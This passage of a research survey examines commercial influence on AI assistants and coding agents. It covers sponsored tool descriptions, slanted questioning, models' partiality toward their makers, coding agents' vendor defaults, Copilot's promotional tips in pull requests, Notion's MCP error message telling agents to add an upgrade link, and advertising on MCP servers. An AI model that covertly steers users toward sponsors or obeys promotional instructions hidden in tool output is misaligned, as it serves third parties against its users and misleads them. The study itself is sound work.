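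Praise without any checkable content, such as "world-class" or "popular among agent developers", had a large effect. When a description combined four kinds of praise, the models picked that tool about 43 points more often. A specific technical claim, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, did no better than a single superlative. Position mattered even more: with two identical listings, the models picked the first 72 points more often than the second. (In a smaller exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the second.)

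Praise could also lead a model to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. In one test, the request was for a program that needed five minutes to run, and the model could choose a tool that stopped after ten seconds or one that allowed thirty minutes. GPT-5.4 nano picked the ten-second tool in 8 percent of trials when its description was plain and in 50 percent when it contained praise. The larger GPT-5.4 mini never picked it, and a real coding agent could notice that the program had stopped and switch tools, which Wang's single-choice test did not allow. The effect is therefore probably smaller for larger models working through a whole task.

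In the exploratory test of five models, a "Sponsored" label made four of them pick the promoted tool 26 to 34 percentage points less often. A warning in the system prompt that some tools came from commercial partners changed only Claude's choices, by 12 points. Listing each tool's limits in separate fields, without sales text, worked better for GPT-5.4 nano, raising its share of correct picks from 49 to 88 percent on tasks where a numerical limit decided which tool was suitable.

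Wang's experiment measures the value of advertising copy to a vendor that writes its own listing, since nobody paid for placement. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for paid advertisements on real MCP servers and found them on 0.57 percent of the servers they could open. Their paper, *Ads for Agents*, also cites experiments in which sponsored tags changed agents' choices.

Wadi and Ma (2026) studied a different variable, the party that a shopping agent represents, in *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* Their result, according to the subtitle, is that "Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias in LLM Recommenders". This makes it harder to make predictions about coding agents, because they work for both the developer and the company that sells the agent.

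### A slanted question

A sponsor can also influence a choice before the assistant makes it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) divided a simulated shopping assistant into two models. The first knew which of two products had a sponsor and asked the customer a question. The second read the answer and chose a product without knowing about the sponsor. The customer was a program that had fixed preferences and always answered truthfully.

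Suppose one pair of headphones is more comfortable, another sounds better, and both have equally good batteries. If the sponsor makes the more comfortable pair, the assistant can ask whether comfort or battery life matters more. A customer who cares most about sound but prefers comfort to battery life will truthfully answer "comfort", and the second model will recommend the sponsor's headphones without favoring the sponsor.

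Li tested 40 cases. The second model chose the sponsored product 40 percent of the time after a neutral question, and just as often when the questioner knew about the sponsor but had been told to remain helpful. The share rose to 70 percent when Li explicitly told the questioner to leave out the rival product's strength. All the cases came from one simple template, so the effect could be a very different size in real shops.

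The mild instruction had no effect here, although a similar one had a large effect in the flight experiment. One likely reason is that the model with the commercial interest could only ask a question, and it still asked about both products' strengths in 39 of the 40 cases. The two experiments also used different models, which may explain part of the difference.

Coding agents ask such questions too. An agent might ask whether the developer prefers a managed database or a self-hosted one, without mentioning that the project could work without a database server. A reviewer who inspected the final choice would find that it followed the developer's answer. In Li's test, an AI judge checked a sample of 20 slanted cases and rated every recommendation consistent with the customer's answer. It detected the slant only when it rated the question separately.

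### Models and their makers' bad news

An assistant's maker also has interests of its own, which a tester can't remove. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, dealt with this by comparing companies. They asked 21 models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI to discuss 206 negative news stories about those seven companies, using 25 differently worded prompts, and scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story.

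The scores form a grid, with model makers as rows and companies in the news as columns. Comparing scores along both rows and columns adjusts for any model that is mild about every company and for any company whose scandals are less serious than others'. Suppose other firms' models score stories about company A 0.05 lower than stories about third companies, while A's own models score them 0.10 higher. The estimated partiality of A's models toward A is then the difference-in-differences, 0.15.

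Finke and Casper's estimate for xAI is 0.15, on a scale where 1 would mean that a model always excused its maker and always condemned everyone else. They found strong evidence of partiality in models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and none in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. But when Catal and colleagues tested code, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest excess of its own company's services. How a model treats its maker in the news may therefore be a poor guide to which cloud provider it chooses, so an audit of coding assistants would need a grid of coding tasks.

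The study measures self-preference but can't show where it came from. Finke and Casper leave open whether the companies intended the preference. A model could have picked it up from training data that the company chose for other reasons.

### What users notice

An adviser's bias does less harm if customers can see it and discount the advice, as they do in Inderst and Ottaviani's model. Experiments suggest that most people don't see it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a participant who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models.

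| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Detection score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7 | 9.5 |

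A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, which accounts for most of the low scores. In the third group, only 22 percent reported any bias, but those who did were correct for 80 percent of the books they named.

Covert persuasion was harder to detect but also less effective. The warning and labels doubled the detection score without significantly reducing the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The books were free, though, and people might take more notice of a label when spending their own money.

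Salvi and colleagues also offered to buy each participant's book for a dollar. Those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as the others, so there was no sign that they valued the books less. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points.

An earlier experiment had similar results for labelled advertisements. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), later retitled *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked product placements into its answers. They assigned each of 179 participants to a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled advertisements. Even among those shown the labels, 49 percent noticed no advertisements. Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without any, but found the practice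 manipulative once they learned of it.

High ratings from users are therefore no evidence that an assistant is free of sponsors, and might even encourage hidden promotion. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, asked people to compare versions of the same answer with an advertisement in different places, and found that the more noticeable placements tended to be less popular. A company that adjusted its assistant to please users could end up with advertisements that few people notice, even if it never decided to hide them.

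### From flights and books to code

Wu and colleagues and the later groups showed that a sentence in a system prompt can change what a model recommends. Coding agents have system prompts too, but none of these groups gave a coding agent a sponsor and measured which services it installed. Models also varied widely in how closely they followed such a sentence, so a result for one assistant can't be assumed to hold for another.

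The size of the effect is much harder to extrapolate to code. In the flight experiment, the model had to overlook a price difference of several hundred dollars to favor the sponsor. Two email services may cost about the same and work equally well, so a weak suggestion might be enough to make a model choose the sponsor's. But the airlines had little to distinguish them except price, whereas models writing code can choose a familiar service nearly every time, and a weak suggestion might not change that habit. The existing experiments don't show which of these differences matters more.

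Commercial influence is probably harder to detect in code than in travel booking, where the traveller sees the recommended flight and its price before paying. Qiu and Mei describe an agent's choice of tools behind the scenes as a more powerful and less visible form of influence than a suggestion in text. The closest evidence is the test by Zhang and colleagues, in which most participants didn't notice that a service had been replaced, though no sponsor was involved.

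The biggest gap concerns trained preferences. Wu and colleagues used only prompts, but they note that a company could also build in a preference by other means, such as rewarding the model during training for choosing the sponsor. Unlike a prompt, a trained preference leaves no text that an employee could leak, an auditor could read, or the company could delete when the contract ends. It could also affect customers who use the model through their own software with their own system prompt. It is unknown whether asking for a comparison table would still help, because a model trained to favour a product might also fill in the table in that product's favour.

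Testing the prompt version on code would be fairly simple. A researcher could send "add email functionality to this app" to the same agent many times under three system prompts. The first would mention no email service, the second would mention a randomly chosen service neutrally, and the third would say that the same service was a sponsor. The neutral mention is necessary because seeing a service's name may itself make a model more likely to use it. Testing a trained preference would require training two copies of an open-weight model, one with the sponsor's examples and one without. Only the maker of a closed model could run that comparison on it.

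## What coding agents in use choose

Coding agents come with a system prompt and tools that their makers selected, so their choices may differ from those of the bare models in most laboratory tests. Researchers have studied these agents by giving them tasks and by reading the code they left in public projects. Most of the task results come from Amplifying and Armature, two companies that sell services to software vendors.

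### Claude Code in four projects

For their February 2026 study of Claude Code, Ong and Vikati set up four small projects: a web application built with the Next.js framework, a React web page without a server, a data service in Python and a command-line program. They wrote 100 prompts, with five wordings for each of 20 categories, and named no product in any of them. A typical prompt was "how do i deploy this?" They ran every prompt that suited a project three times with each of three Claude models, and wiped the agent's changes after each run. A separate copy of Claude Code then read each of the 2,430 responses and recorded the main choice.

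The table shows the four most concentrated categories, then the three in which Claude Code's most frequent choice was to write its own code. The pick rate here is the share of runs in which Claude Code made the given choice, counting only runs with an identifiable choice.

| Task | Most frequent choice | Pick rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and releasing each change automatically | GitHub Actions | 94 |
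| Payments | Stripe | 91 |
| Ready-made interface parts, such as buttons | shadcn/ui | 90 |
| Hosting | Vercel | 77 |
| Feature flags (switches that turn a feature on for some users) | Own code | 69 |
| Login | Own code | 48 |
| Live updates | Own code | 21 |

Hosting was even more concentrated within each type of project. Claude Code chose Vercel every time for the two JavaScript web projects, and Railway 82 percent of the time for the Python service. It never chose Amazon or another traditional cloud provider as its main host, although Amazon was the top choice for cloud hosting when Zhang and colleagues tested models from 2024.

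Claude Code wrote its own solution in 252 of the 2,073 runs with an identifiable choice. Ong and Vikati's conclusion that "agents build, not buy" is too strong, because Claude Code used an existing product in the other 88 percent. Its own code could include free libraries, and for Python logins it always assembled the system from libraries such as passlib. Still, for a company like LaunchDarkly, which sells feature flags and was chosen 21 percent of the time, the main competitor was the agent's own code. A sponsor in that position could gain more by making the agent less willing to write the feature itself than by beating rival vendors.

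These percentages are based only on runs with an identifiable choice. For feature flags, that was 80 of 135 runs, so Claude Code wrote its own feature flags in 41 percent of all runs. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of the recorded choices by hand and found about 85 percent correct. Errors at that rate would hardly affect the result for GitHub Actions, but they could reverse the order for background jobs, where BullMQ led Inngest by 14 choices to 13.

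A new model can change the default completely. To connect the Next.js project to its database, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the Prisma library 79 percent of the time, Opus 4.5 chose it 40 percent of the time, and Opus 4.6 always chose Drizzle, a newer rival. Ong and Vikati attribute such shifts to more recent training data. That is plausible, but Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differed widely despite belonging to the same generation, so the age of the data is probably not the whole explanation. The samples are also small, with at most 15 answers per model. Still, the example shows that a vendor can lose its place without any sign that a competitor paid.

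### Different agents, different products

In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 60 prompts in 12 categories. The two agents had the same most frequent choice in seven categories. In six of these it was to write their own code, and in the seventh it was Grafana, for collecting logs. For text messages and push alerts, Claude Code chose Twilio 59 percent of the time and Codex 25 percent. For running code close to users, Codex chose Cloudflare Workers 49 percent of the time and Claude Code 9 percent.

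Many of the prompts were questions about what to use, so the agents often made recommendations rather than installing software. The test environment may also have affected the results. In one run that Ong reproduces, Codex reported that it could not reach npm's registry, which might lead any agent to write its own code.

Armature's tests were larger and closer to real work. Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026) reports that Armature ran 16,893 sessions in which Claude Code, Codex and Cursor wrote and ran code. A Gemini model played the developer, and the prompts imitated four kinds of user, from a beginner describing a symptom to an engineer bound by a large company's compliance rules. All three agents chose the same vendor in 42 percent of cases. Armature published only 5,292 of the sessions, so how it selected them could have affected this figure.

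Armature and Amplifying both found that coding agents choose Stripe for payments about nine times in ten. For databases, Armature found that Neon came first, with 66 percent, while Ong and Vikati found that PostgreSQL did, with 58 percent. Neon hosts PostgreSQL databases, so these results conflict less than they seem to. The top choice can depend on whether a study counts the software or the company that runs it.

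The agents also differed in how often they searched the web. Codex did so in 94 percent of Armature's sessions, Cursor in 67 percent and Claude Code in about 30 percent. Some choices depended on what the agents read. They regularly chose Postmark over the email service Mailgun when they saw "1-day retention" in the description of Mailgun's free plan. PayPal came up in 139 sessions but was never chosen, despite being well known.

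### The same questions in English and Chinese

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, asked three agents 60 questions in English and again in Chinese. One was Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5. The other two were made by the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai for their own models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. No prompt named a vendor or mentioned China, and all requests came from US internet addresses.

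When prompted in English, each agent chose vendors that mainly serve mainland China less than 2 percent of the time. When prompted in Chinese, Claude Code chose them 20 percent of the time, Kimi 26 percent and GLM 31 percent. The increase was greatest for text messages and push alerts, where Chinese vendors made up just over half of all three agents' choices. There was often a practical reason to choose a Chinese vendor. Google's push-notification service, for example, does not reach Android phones in China. Kimi and GLM usually kept the Western product and added a Chinese one for users in China.

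Claude Code's first choice changed in 30 percent of the paired answers and GLM's in 61 percent. Not all of this was due to language, because when Ong and Vikati repeated a prompt unchanged, the first choice still changed 21 percent of the time for Claude Code and 35 percent for GLM.

### Products that the agents' makers own

Two acquisitions allow a rough test of whether coding agents favor their own makers' products. OpenAI paid $1.1 billion for Statsig, which sells feature flags, and Anthropic bought Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in December 2025, according to Amplifying's slides for the comparison of Codex and Claude Code. There, Codex chose Statsig in 20 of 75 answers about feature flags, and Claude Code never did. Claude Code chose Bun in 19 of 30 answers about how to run JavaScript, and Codex chose it in 4 (13 percent), though Ong and Vikati's July report gives Codex's figure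 as 2 percent. Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28 percent of its answers and Codex mentioned Bun in 73 percent, so each agent had information about the other company's product.

Both gaps favour the owner, but two agents can differ this much for other reasons. The gap for Twilio, which neither company owns, was 34 percentage points, larger than Statsig's 27. The 30 answers behind Bun's 50-point gap came from five wordings in two projects, each run three times, so they are not 30 independent observations. A choice of Bun could also be only partial, as in one answer where Claude Code recommended Bun for speed but added that the application's server would still run on Node.js, Bun's established rival.

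Agents from other companies provide a baseline. In July, Ong and Vikati tested Kimi and GLM on 48 of the March tasks on which Codex and Claude Code had disagreed. Statsig appeared in 17 to 24 percent of their answers about feature flags, slightly below Codex's 27 percent. This suggests that Claude Code's avoidance of Statsig is more unusual than Codex's use of it. Bun appeared in three or four of the ten relevant answers from both Kimi and GLM, about midway between the rates for Codex and Claude Code. The comparison is crude because the tasks were a selected subset and the models were newer, but it suggests that Claude Code uses Bun somewhat more than other companies' agents do, while Codex uses Statsig only a little more.

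The February data also weaken the case that Claude Code favors Bun because Anthropic owns it. Bun can also install packages. When Ong and Vikati asked which tool to use for that, Claude Code chose Bun 20 percent of the time and its rival pnpm 56 percent. A general preference for Anthropic's own tools should have helped Bun there.

Even a clear excess would not show that ownership caused it. A company may buy a tool because its engineers already like it, just as drug companies court doctors who already prescribe their products. Ong says the data cannot distinguish deliberate tuning from the composition of the training data or coincidence. Researchers would learn more from an event study that put the same questions to each company's models from before and after the purchase, and to other companies' models from the same dates.

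The most lopsided result was for AI models, the makers' main product. When asked in the July prompts which model an application should call, Claude Code named its own maker, Anthropic, in all 60 answers, half of them in Chinese. In English, Kimi named Anthropic 57 percent of the time and GLM 19 percent, and neither named its own maker. In Chinese, each recommended its own maker in about half of its answers but recommended DeepSeek, a competitor, more often.

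Claude Code's result is strong evidence of self-preference in the finished product but weaker evidence of it in the model, because Anthropic's system prompt, which Ong and Vikati could not see, may have steered the answers. Anthropic is also a convenient choice for a developer who already pays for Claude. Convenience is a weaker justification for the answers in Chinese, where Kimi warned that paying for Claude and connecting to it from China were difficult.

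OpenAI's Dots go further, because the preference seems to be part of the product's design. Dots, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, are always-on agents with their own cloud computers (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). Amplifying found that when Dots build an application, they default to OpenAI's own platform, which runs on Cloudflare, rather than to outside services. They publish the result through ChatGPT Sites, which OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites* recommends for projects such as dashboards and customer support apps.

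Including a host with the agent can help the user. Meta's agent Muse, given the same task, built working servers but did not finish making the application public. But a hosting company can hardly compete for a customer whose agent already comes with a host. This now affects many more people. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced in December 2026 that Dots were available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, many of whom will never have chosen a hosting company.

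### The companies behind the numbers

Amplifying sells vendors benchmarks that come with "playbooks" for improving the result. According to its guide to its work, it also tests whether changes to a vendor's documentation or tools help agents use the product. Armature is more direct, describing the research in a passage quoted by Pinggy as part of work on "how to influence coding agents' choices and get products picked".

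Both companies therefore benefit if vendors believe that agents' choices are lopsided, important and possible to change. This is a reason to distrust their framing more than their counts. For example, Ong and Vikati warn vendors that a product the agent doesn't pick is "invisible" to a growing share of new projects, but in the same data Claude Code suggested the hosting company Netlify as an alternative 67 times, so a developer who read the answers would have seen it. The choice of categories also affects the results. Claude Code wrote its own code instead of using an existing product in 12 percent of identifiable choices in February, 33 percent in March and 19 percent of Armature's sessions, so no single figure describes how often it does this.

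Amplifying's counts are easier to check than those in most commercial research. Ong and Vikati published the February prompts and responses, and Ong reviewed all 1,470 March responses by hand, correcting 224 of the choices that software had recorded. The lopsided results are also unlikely to be made up, because academic researchers with nothing to sell to vendors found similar concentration in laboratory tests.

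### Code that agents left in public

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined real work instead of set tasks. It covered 26,760 pull requests written by Claude Code, Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Devin in 1,832 public projects. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, which its maintainers can accept or reject. Twist and Zhang extracted every line that imported a library and every new entry in the files where projects list the outside packages they depend on.

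The agents imported a library in 29.5 percent of the pull requests and used 3,988 different external libraries in all. Twist and Zhang contrast this variety with laboratory tests such as those by Twist and colleagues, in which each model used fewer than 40 libraries.

Both findings can be true because most imports in the pull requests reflect a choice that somebody made earlier, while the laboratory tests and Amplifying's prompts cover projects that don't yet have a library for the task. For example, an agent that fixes a button in a React application imports React because the application already uses it. Only 345 pull requests, or 1.3 percent of the total, added a new dependency, while 5,823 imported an external library.

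The number of different libraries is also a poor measure of variety within one kind of task. An agent that always used the same library for a given kind of task could use 1,000 libraries across 1,000 kinds of task without ever choosing a competing one. To measure concentration, Twist and Zhang would have had to group the libraries by purpose, which they did only for the most common ones. Although the agents used many libraries, they used a few heavily. React appeared in 1,013 of the 2,847 TypeScript pull requests that imported an external library, and the testing tool pytest appeared in 812 of the 1,914 such pull requests in Python.

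New dependencies are closer to a real choice. They also look diverse, with 1,119 different packages among 2,128 additions, but much of this variety comes from a few pull requests that created whole projects and added many packages at once. Most of the packages that agents added repeatedly were free tools for testing and development, and few were tied to a paid product. The data don't show whether the developer had asked for a particular library.

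Some details do match Amplifying's results. The ten libraries that agents imported most often in TypeScript include Drizzle but not Prisma. The testing tool Vitest ranks second, and the older Jest is not on the list. Neither result is strong evidence, because a few busy projects could account for Drizzle's 97 pull requests, and this method undercounts Jest, which works without an import line.

The 1.3 percent figure could be too low. Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in just 9 of 7,480 TypeScript pull requests, although JavaScript developers add packages freely. Their software read only fragments of the changed files and may have missed some additions. The projects were public and fairly popular, with at least 100 stars on GitHub, so most were already established. An agent would have many more choices to make in a new commercial application in a private repository.

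Maintainers seem to look at new dependencies more closely than at other changes. They accepted 65.5 percent of the Python pull requests that added a dependency, compared with 76.1 percent of all Python pull requests. The pull requests that added dependencies may have been larger or worse in other ways, but whatever the reason for a rejection, it keeps the agent's default choice out of the project.

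### From choices to downloads and sales

None of the studies described here connects agents' choices to what vendors gain, which researchers would have to do to show that an agent's default affects a market. Ong and Vikati state that their results are not adoption data, and Twist and Zhang counted lines of code rather than customers. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* counted 514,000 public pull requests marked as Claude Code's and 172,000 marked as Codex's in its latest complete week, but it measures how much agents are used, not which products benefit.

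Package downloads are the easiest measure to obtain, but they are also easy to misread. If downloads of Drizzle rose after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the new model may have caused the rise, or Drizzle may already have been growing and the model may have learned to prefer it for that reason. Total downloads may also rise because agents write more software. And an agent that rebuilds a project in a fresh environment for each test can download the same package many times, even if no new developer adopts it.

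Comparing Drizzle with Prisma over the same weeks would control for the general growth in software, but not for any growth Drizzle already had under way. Comparing agents would work better. If the March pick rates carry over to real projects, new applications written with Claude Code should use Twilio more often than similar ones written with Codex. Because developers choose their own agents, the projects would need careful matching. If an agent's maker changed something for all users on a known date, such as the system prompt, researchers could run an event study like those of doctors' lunches.

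Measuring sign-ups and revenue would require vendors' own records. A vendor could ask new customers whether an agent had recommended its service, but would still not know how many of those customers would have chosen it anyway.

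## Promotions found inside coding tools

In 2026, developers and researchers who looked directly at the text that coding tools write and read found promotion in both. Counts of what coding agents choose can't show whether anyone promoted the product they chose most often.

### Copilot's tips in pull requests

In March 2026 a member of a software team asked GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, to correct a typo in a pull request. Copilot fixed the typo and also added a line to the pull request's description, inviting readers to start Copilot tasks "from anywhere on your macOS or Windows machine with Raycast". The line linked the name Raycast, which is a program for opening applications and searching files. Zach Manson, a developer on the team, published a screenshot on March 30. Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026)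 reports that a search for the same sentence found more than 11,000 pull requests.

These lines mentioned many products besides Raycast, including Slack, Microsoft Teams and code editors from several companies. According to heise's *Advertisement or tip?*, Copilot put each line after a hidden comment that marked it as a coding agent tip, and the news site Neowin found such tips in 1.5 million pull requests. A commenter in pavo-etc's Hacker News thread, *Copilot edited an ad into my PR*, traced the tips to May 2025, when GitHub released the coding agent, and gave an example that named the project-tracking tools Jira, Azure Boards and Linear. Both totals are rough because they come from simple searches.

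Microsoft says the tips were not advertisements. Martin Woodward, GitHub's vice president of developer relations, said that GitHub "does not and does not plan to include advertisements", and that a programming error had made a tip appear in the wrong place. Windows Latest reports that GitHub had meant the tips only for pull requests that Copilot opened itself. Until late March, Copilot responded to a request for changes by opening a new pull request on top of the developer's own. GitHub then let Copilot edit the developer's pull request directly, and the tips began to appear there too. Raycast denied having any advertising or joint marketing deal with Microsoft, according to Windows Latest and Notebookcheck.

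The evidence supports both companies on the question of payment. GitHub had its own reason to mention Raycast, because people can give Copilot work from Raycast through an extension that GitHub announced in *Start and track Copilot coding agent tasks from Raycast* (2025). Ten days before Manson's post, GitHub added a way to watch that work in progress, which it announced in *Monitor Copilot coding agent logs live in Raycast* (2026). The other reported tips also described ways to use Copilot, some through Microsoft's own products. On the reported totals, fewer than one tip in a hundred mentioned Raycast, which gives little sign of a special arrangement.

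The programming error explains only where the tips appeared. Tim Rogers of the Copilot team said that GitHub had included them to help developers learn new ways to use the agent, and called this "the wrong judgement call". GitHub has since removed the tips from pull requests. Nobody is known to have paid for them, but Copilot put promotion for its maker's product into descriptions that colleagues would normally assume the developer had written.

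The tips were in the descriptions, not the code, so they didn't add Raycast to anyone's program. But GitHub uses material from many of its users to train Microsoft's models, and Windows Central wonders whether a model could learn from such text to promote products by accident. This would be a version of the loop that Ong described, though nobody has shown that it has happened with the tips.

### An upgrade link in Notion's error message

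In November 2026 users found promotion in text that an agent reads. Notion sells software for notes and shared databases, and its MCP server gives agents access to a customer's workspace. Notion limits how many SQL database queries an agent can make there in an hour. *Ads in MCP Tool Results* (yahhi, 2026) reports that when one user reached the limit, the agent got the data through a saved view and finished the task, then ended its answer with a "Try it free" link to Notion Business, a paid plan. In Claude, the link opened a page with the names of both Claude and Notion. The user thought Claude itself was running a promotion until the agent explained that it was following Notion's error message.

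An agent reads a tool's description before using the tool. According to Botmonster Tech's *Notion's MCP server tells your AI agent to upsell you* (2026), the description of Notion's query tool included an instruction to follow the guidance in the result if the agent hit the limit. The error message listed two options, trying again later or starting a trial, and the agent had to mention both in its final answer. A separate setting applied this requirement even when the agent had found the data another way. Notion also specified that the offer appear as a short labelled link. The link's web address recorded which AI program the customer was using, so Notion could tell where its clicks came from.

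In public files on GitHub, yahhi traced the message from a short error in July to an error with a "learn more" link in September and the full set of instructions by November 11. The fields that carried these instructions are not part of the MCP standard.

Part of this is easy to defend. yahhi considers it fair for a service to tell users that they have reached a limit and can pay to raise it, and the message also said they could wait for free. Botmonster Tech objects that the short link hid the tracking address, but most web links have a label and many contain tracking codes. The setting for successful tasks is harder to justify. A user might want to know that the agent had to use a workaround, but doesn't need a sales offer for a task the agent has already finished. Because the offer came in the agent's own answer, the user in yahhi's account didn't know which company was making it.

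According to Botmonster Tech, Anthropic's policy for connectors listed in Claude bans both software that serves advertisements and tools that fetch outside instructions for Claude to carry out. Notion's message seems to conflict with the rule on outside instructions. It would also break the advertising rule if a company's offer of its own upgrade counts as an advertisement. Notion had made no public statement by late November.

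Users saw both Claude and Gemini (in Google's Antigravity coding tool) pass on the message. Botmonster Tech suggests that agents trust a server the user has installed more than an unknown web page, and so follow instructions from it that they would otherwise refuse. That is plausible, but two sightings can't show how often agents follow such a message, because users whose agents ignored it would have had nothing to report.

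### A census of advertising on MCP servers

Pouryousef and colleagues tried to measure how common advertising is across public MCP servers. They counted only content with a sign of a paid relationship, such as a sponsored listing or an affiliate link, which contains a code that lets a seller pay a commission to whoever referred the customer. They would not have counted Notion's offer of its own plan.

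The researchers searched for servers in package registries, the public logs of websites' security certificates, 41 directories of MCP servers, and configuration files that developers had posted on GitHub. They also looked up 173 advertising networks that target AI agents. This gave them 332,130 endpoints, the addresses at which programs can reach a server. On November 12, 2026, they sent each endpoint the protocol's standard greeting, and 101,363 replied and listed their tools.

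Next, the researchers called tools that seemed safe to test. They chose tools that only read data and left out any that might expose private information or charge an advertiser for a click. A language model wrote a suitable query for each tool, and 214,186 tools on 79,892 servers returned usable results. Software searched the tools' descriptions and results for signs of advertising, and language models then checked flagged servers and samples of the others. This check was necessary because many matches had nothing to do with advertising, such as "commission" in "European Commission".

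Of the 101,363 open endpoints, 579 (0.57 percent) showed evidence of advertising. The descriptions of 495 servers mentioned sponsored or affiliate content, and 226 servers returned advertisements in their results, with 142 in both groups. Pouryousef and colleagues found advertising even less often in packages that run on the user's own computer (52 of 122,656).

Advertising networks place many of the advertisements people see on the web, but they seem to play a smaller role on MCP servers. Only 10 server descriptions mentioned one of the 173 networks, and on about half of the 226 servers the operator had placed the advertisements itself. Operators placed 54 percent of the advertisements, and other identifiable parties placed 4 percent. The researchers couldn't tell who had placed the remaining 42 percent. Networks may be responsible for more than these figures suggest, because an operator's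 own advertisements are the easiest to trace.

Most of the advertisements from operators were affiliate links. Pouryousef and colleagues counted 2,954 of these on 97 servers, compared with 197 sponsored items on 9 servers. An operator can attach an affiliate code to a search result that would have appeared anyway, whereas a sponsored item is an extra result that can push others down the list and so change what an agent chooses. Affiliate commissions still give the operator a reason to favour products that pay, as in Inderst and Ottaviani's model, but the census doesn't show whether any operator did so.

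The researchers also checked 6,499 advertisements for five kinds of disclosure, based on European law and guidance from the US Federal Trade Commission.

| Disclosure to the agent | Share of advertisements (%) |
|---|---|
| Name of the advertiser | 30.0 |
| Commercial relationship | 28.7 |
| Explicit sponsored label | 9.3 |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5 |
| Reason for showing this advertisement | 5.5 |
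| None of the five | 42.2 |

The 9.3 percent figure on its own makes disclosure look rarer than it was, since an operator can say that it earns a commission without using the word "sponsored". The percentages also count advertisements rather than servers, so a server that returned dozens of links counted for more than a server that returned one. Even a full disclosure might never reach the user, because the label is text that the model reads and can leave out of its answer, as models often did in the experiments with sponsoring airlines. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose a standard label that the user's software would display regardless of what the model wrote.

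In 64.9 percent of the advertisements, the link hid its destination. Most of these links went through the operator's own site and the rest through an affiliate network, either of which can record the click before forwarding the visitor to the seller. This is a normal way to track referrals and is not in itself a sign of deception, but an agent that doesn't open the link first may recommend it without identifying its destination. Existing ad blockers would be little help, because EasyList, a widely used blocklist, matched only 4.5 percent of the links.

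The advertisements changed with the user's question. Pouryousef and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of advertisements that two responses share by the number that appear in either. If two responses each contain eight advertisements and have six in common, there are ten different ones, and the index is 0.6. When the researchers repeated a query, the index was 0.94. It fell by 0.42 when they changed the topic and by 0.40 when they changed only the intent, for instance by asking to buy a product instead of just naming it. This could happen without targeting, because if an operator adds its affiliate code to every search result, the advertisements will change whenever the results do.

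### Why the census gives a lower bound

The number of servers with advertising is almost certainly higher than 579. Another 159,724 endpoints required a login, so the researchers couldn't see what customers see there. Two of the largest directories, PulseMCP and mcpservers.org, blocked automated crawling, so the count omits servers listed only there. On the open servers, the researchers avoided tools that might change something, and fewer than half of the tools they considered safe returned a usable result. They sent a small number of queries from one location on a few dates, so they would have missed advertisements that appear only for other questions or in other countries.

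From their samples, they estimate that 496 of 87,958 servers return advertisements, about twice the 226 they confirmed. The estimate relies on one language model's labels, while each confirmed case required agreement between two models.

It is less clear that 0.57 percent is a lower bound for MCP servers as a whole. Many of the servers behind a login may be companies' internal tools, which have nothing to advertise, so including them could lower the share. The figure also does not measure how often agents encounter advertising, because the census counts an unused server the same as a very popular one.

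Much of this advertising may also have nothing to do with software. Pouryousef and colleagues mention the travel site Expedia, Amazon and eBay among the visible destinations. A coding agent connected to a database and a code repository might never come across such a server.

### How the makers earn money from other companies

Several companies that make coding assistants also sell advertising, though mostly in their chat and search products. OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Users could avoid them by paying for the Plus or Pro plan, or by accepting fewer free messages a day (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026, *Monetizing Intelligence*). By the end of August, OpenAI reported that it was earning advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Microsoft sells advertisements in Copilot, its general-purpose assistant, which is separate from GitHub Copilot.

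OpenAI selects advertisements based on the content of a conversation but says the advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. An audit by Lurie and colleagues, cited by Pouryousef and colleagues, found that the advertisements appeared below the answer and separate from its text. This placement does not establish that the answers are unaffected.

Some coding tools have also carried advertisements. In early 2026 the coding agent Amp had an ad-supported plan that gave users $10 a day of free access to Claude Opus 4.5. Of the 173 advertising networks in the census, 107 place advertisements only in chat apps and in the programs people use to run agents. Some of these networks seem to be aimed at developers waiting for an agent to finish, judging by names such as ClaudeCash, IdleDev and opencode-ads. An advertisement on the developer's screen need not affect the code if the model never reads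 it and nobody trains the model to favour the advertisers.

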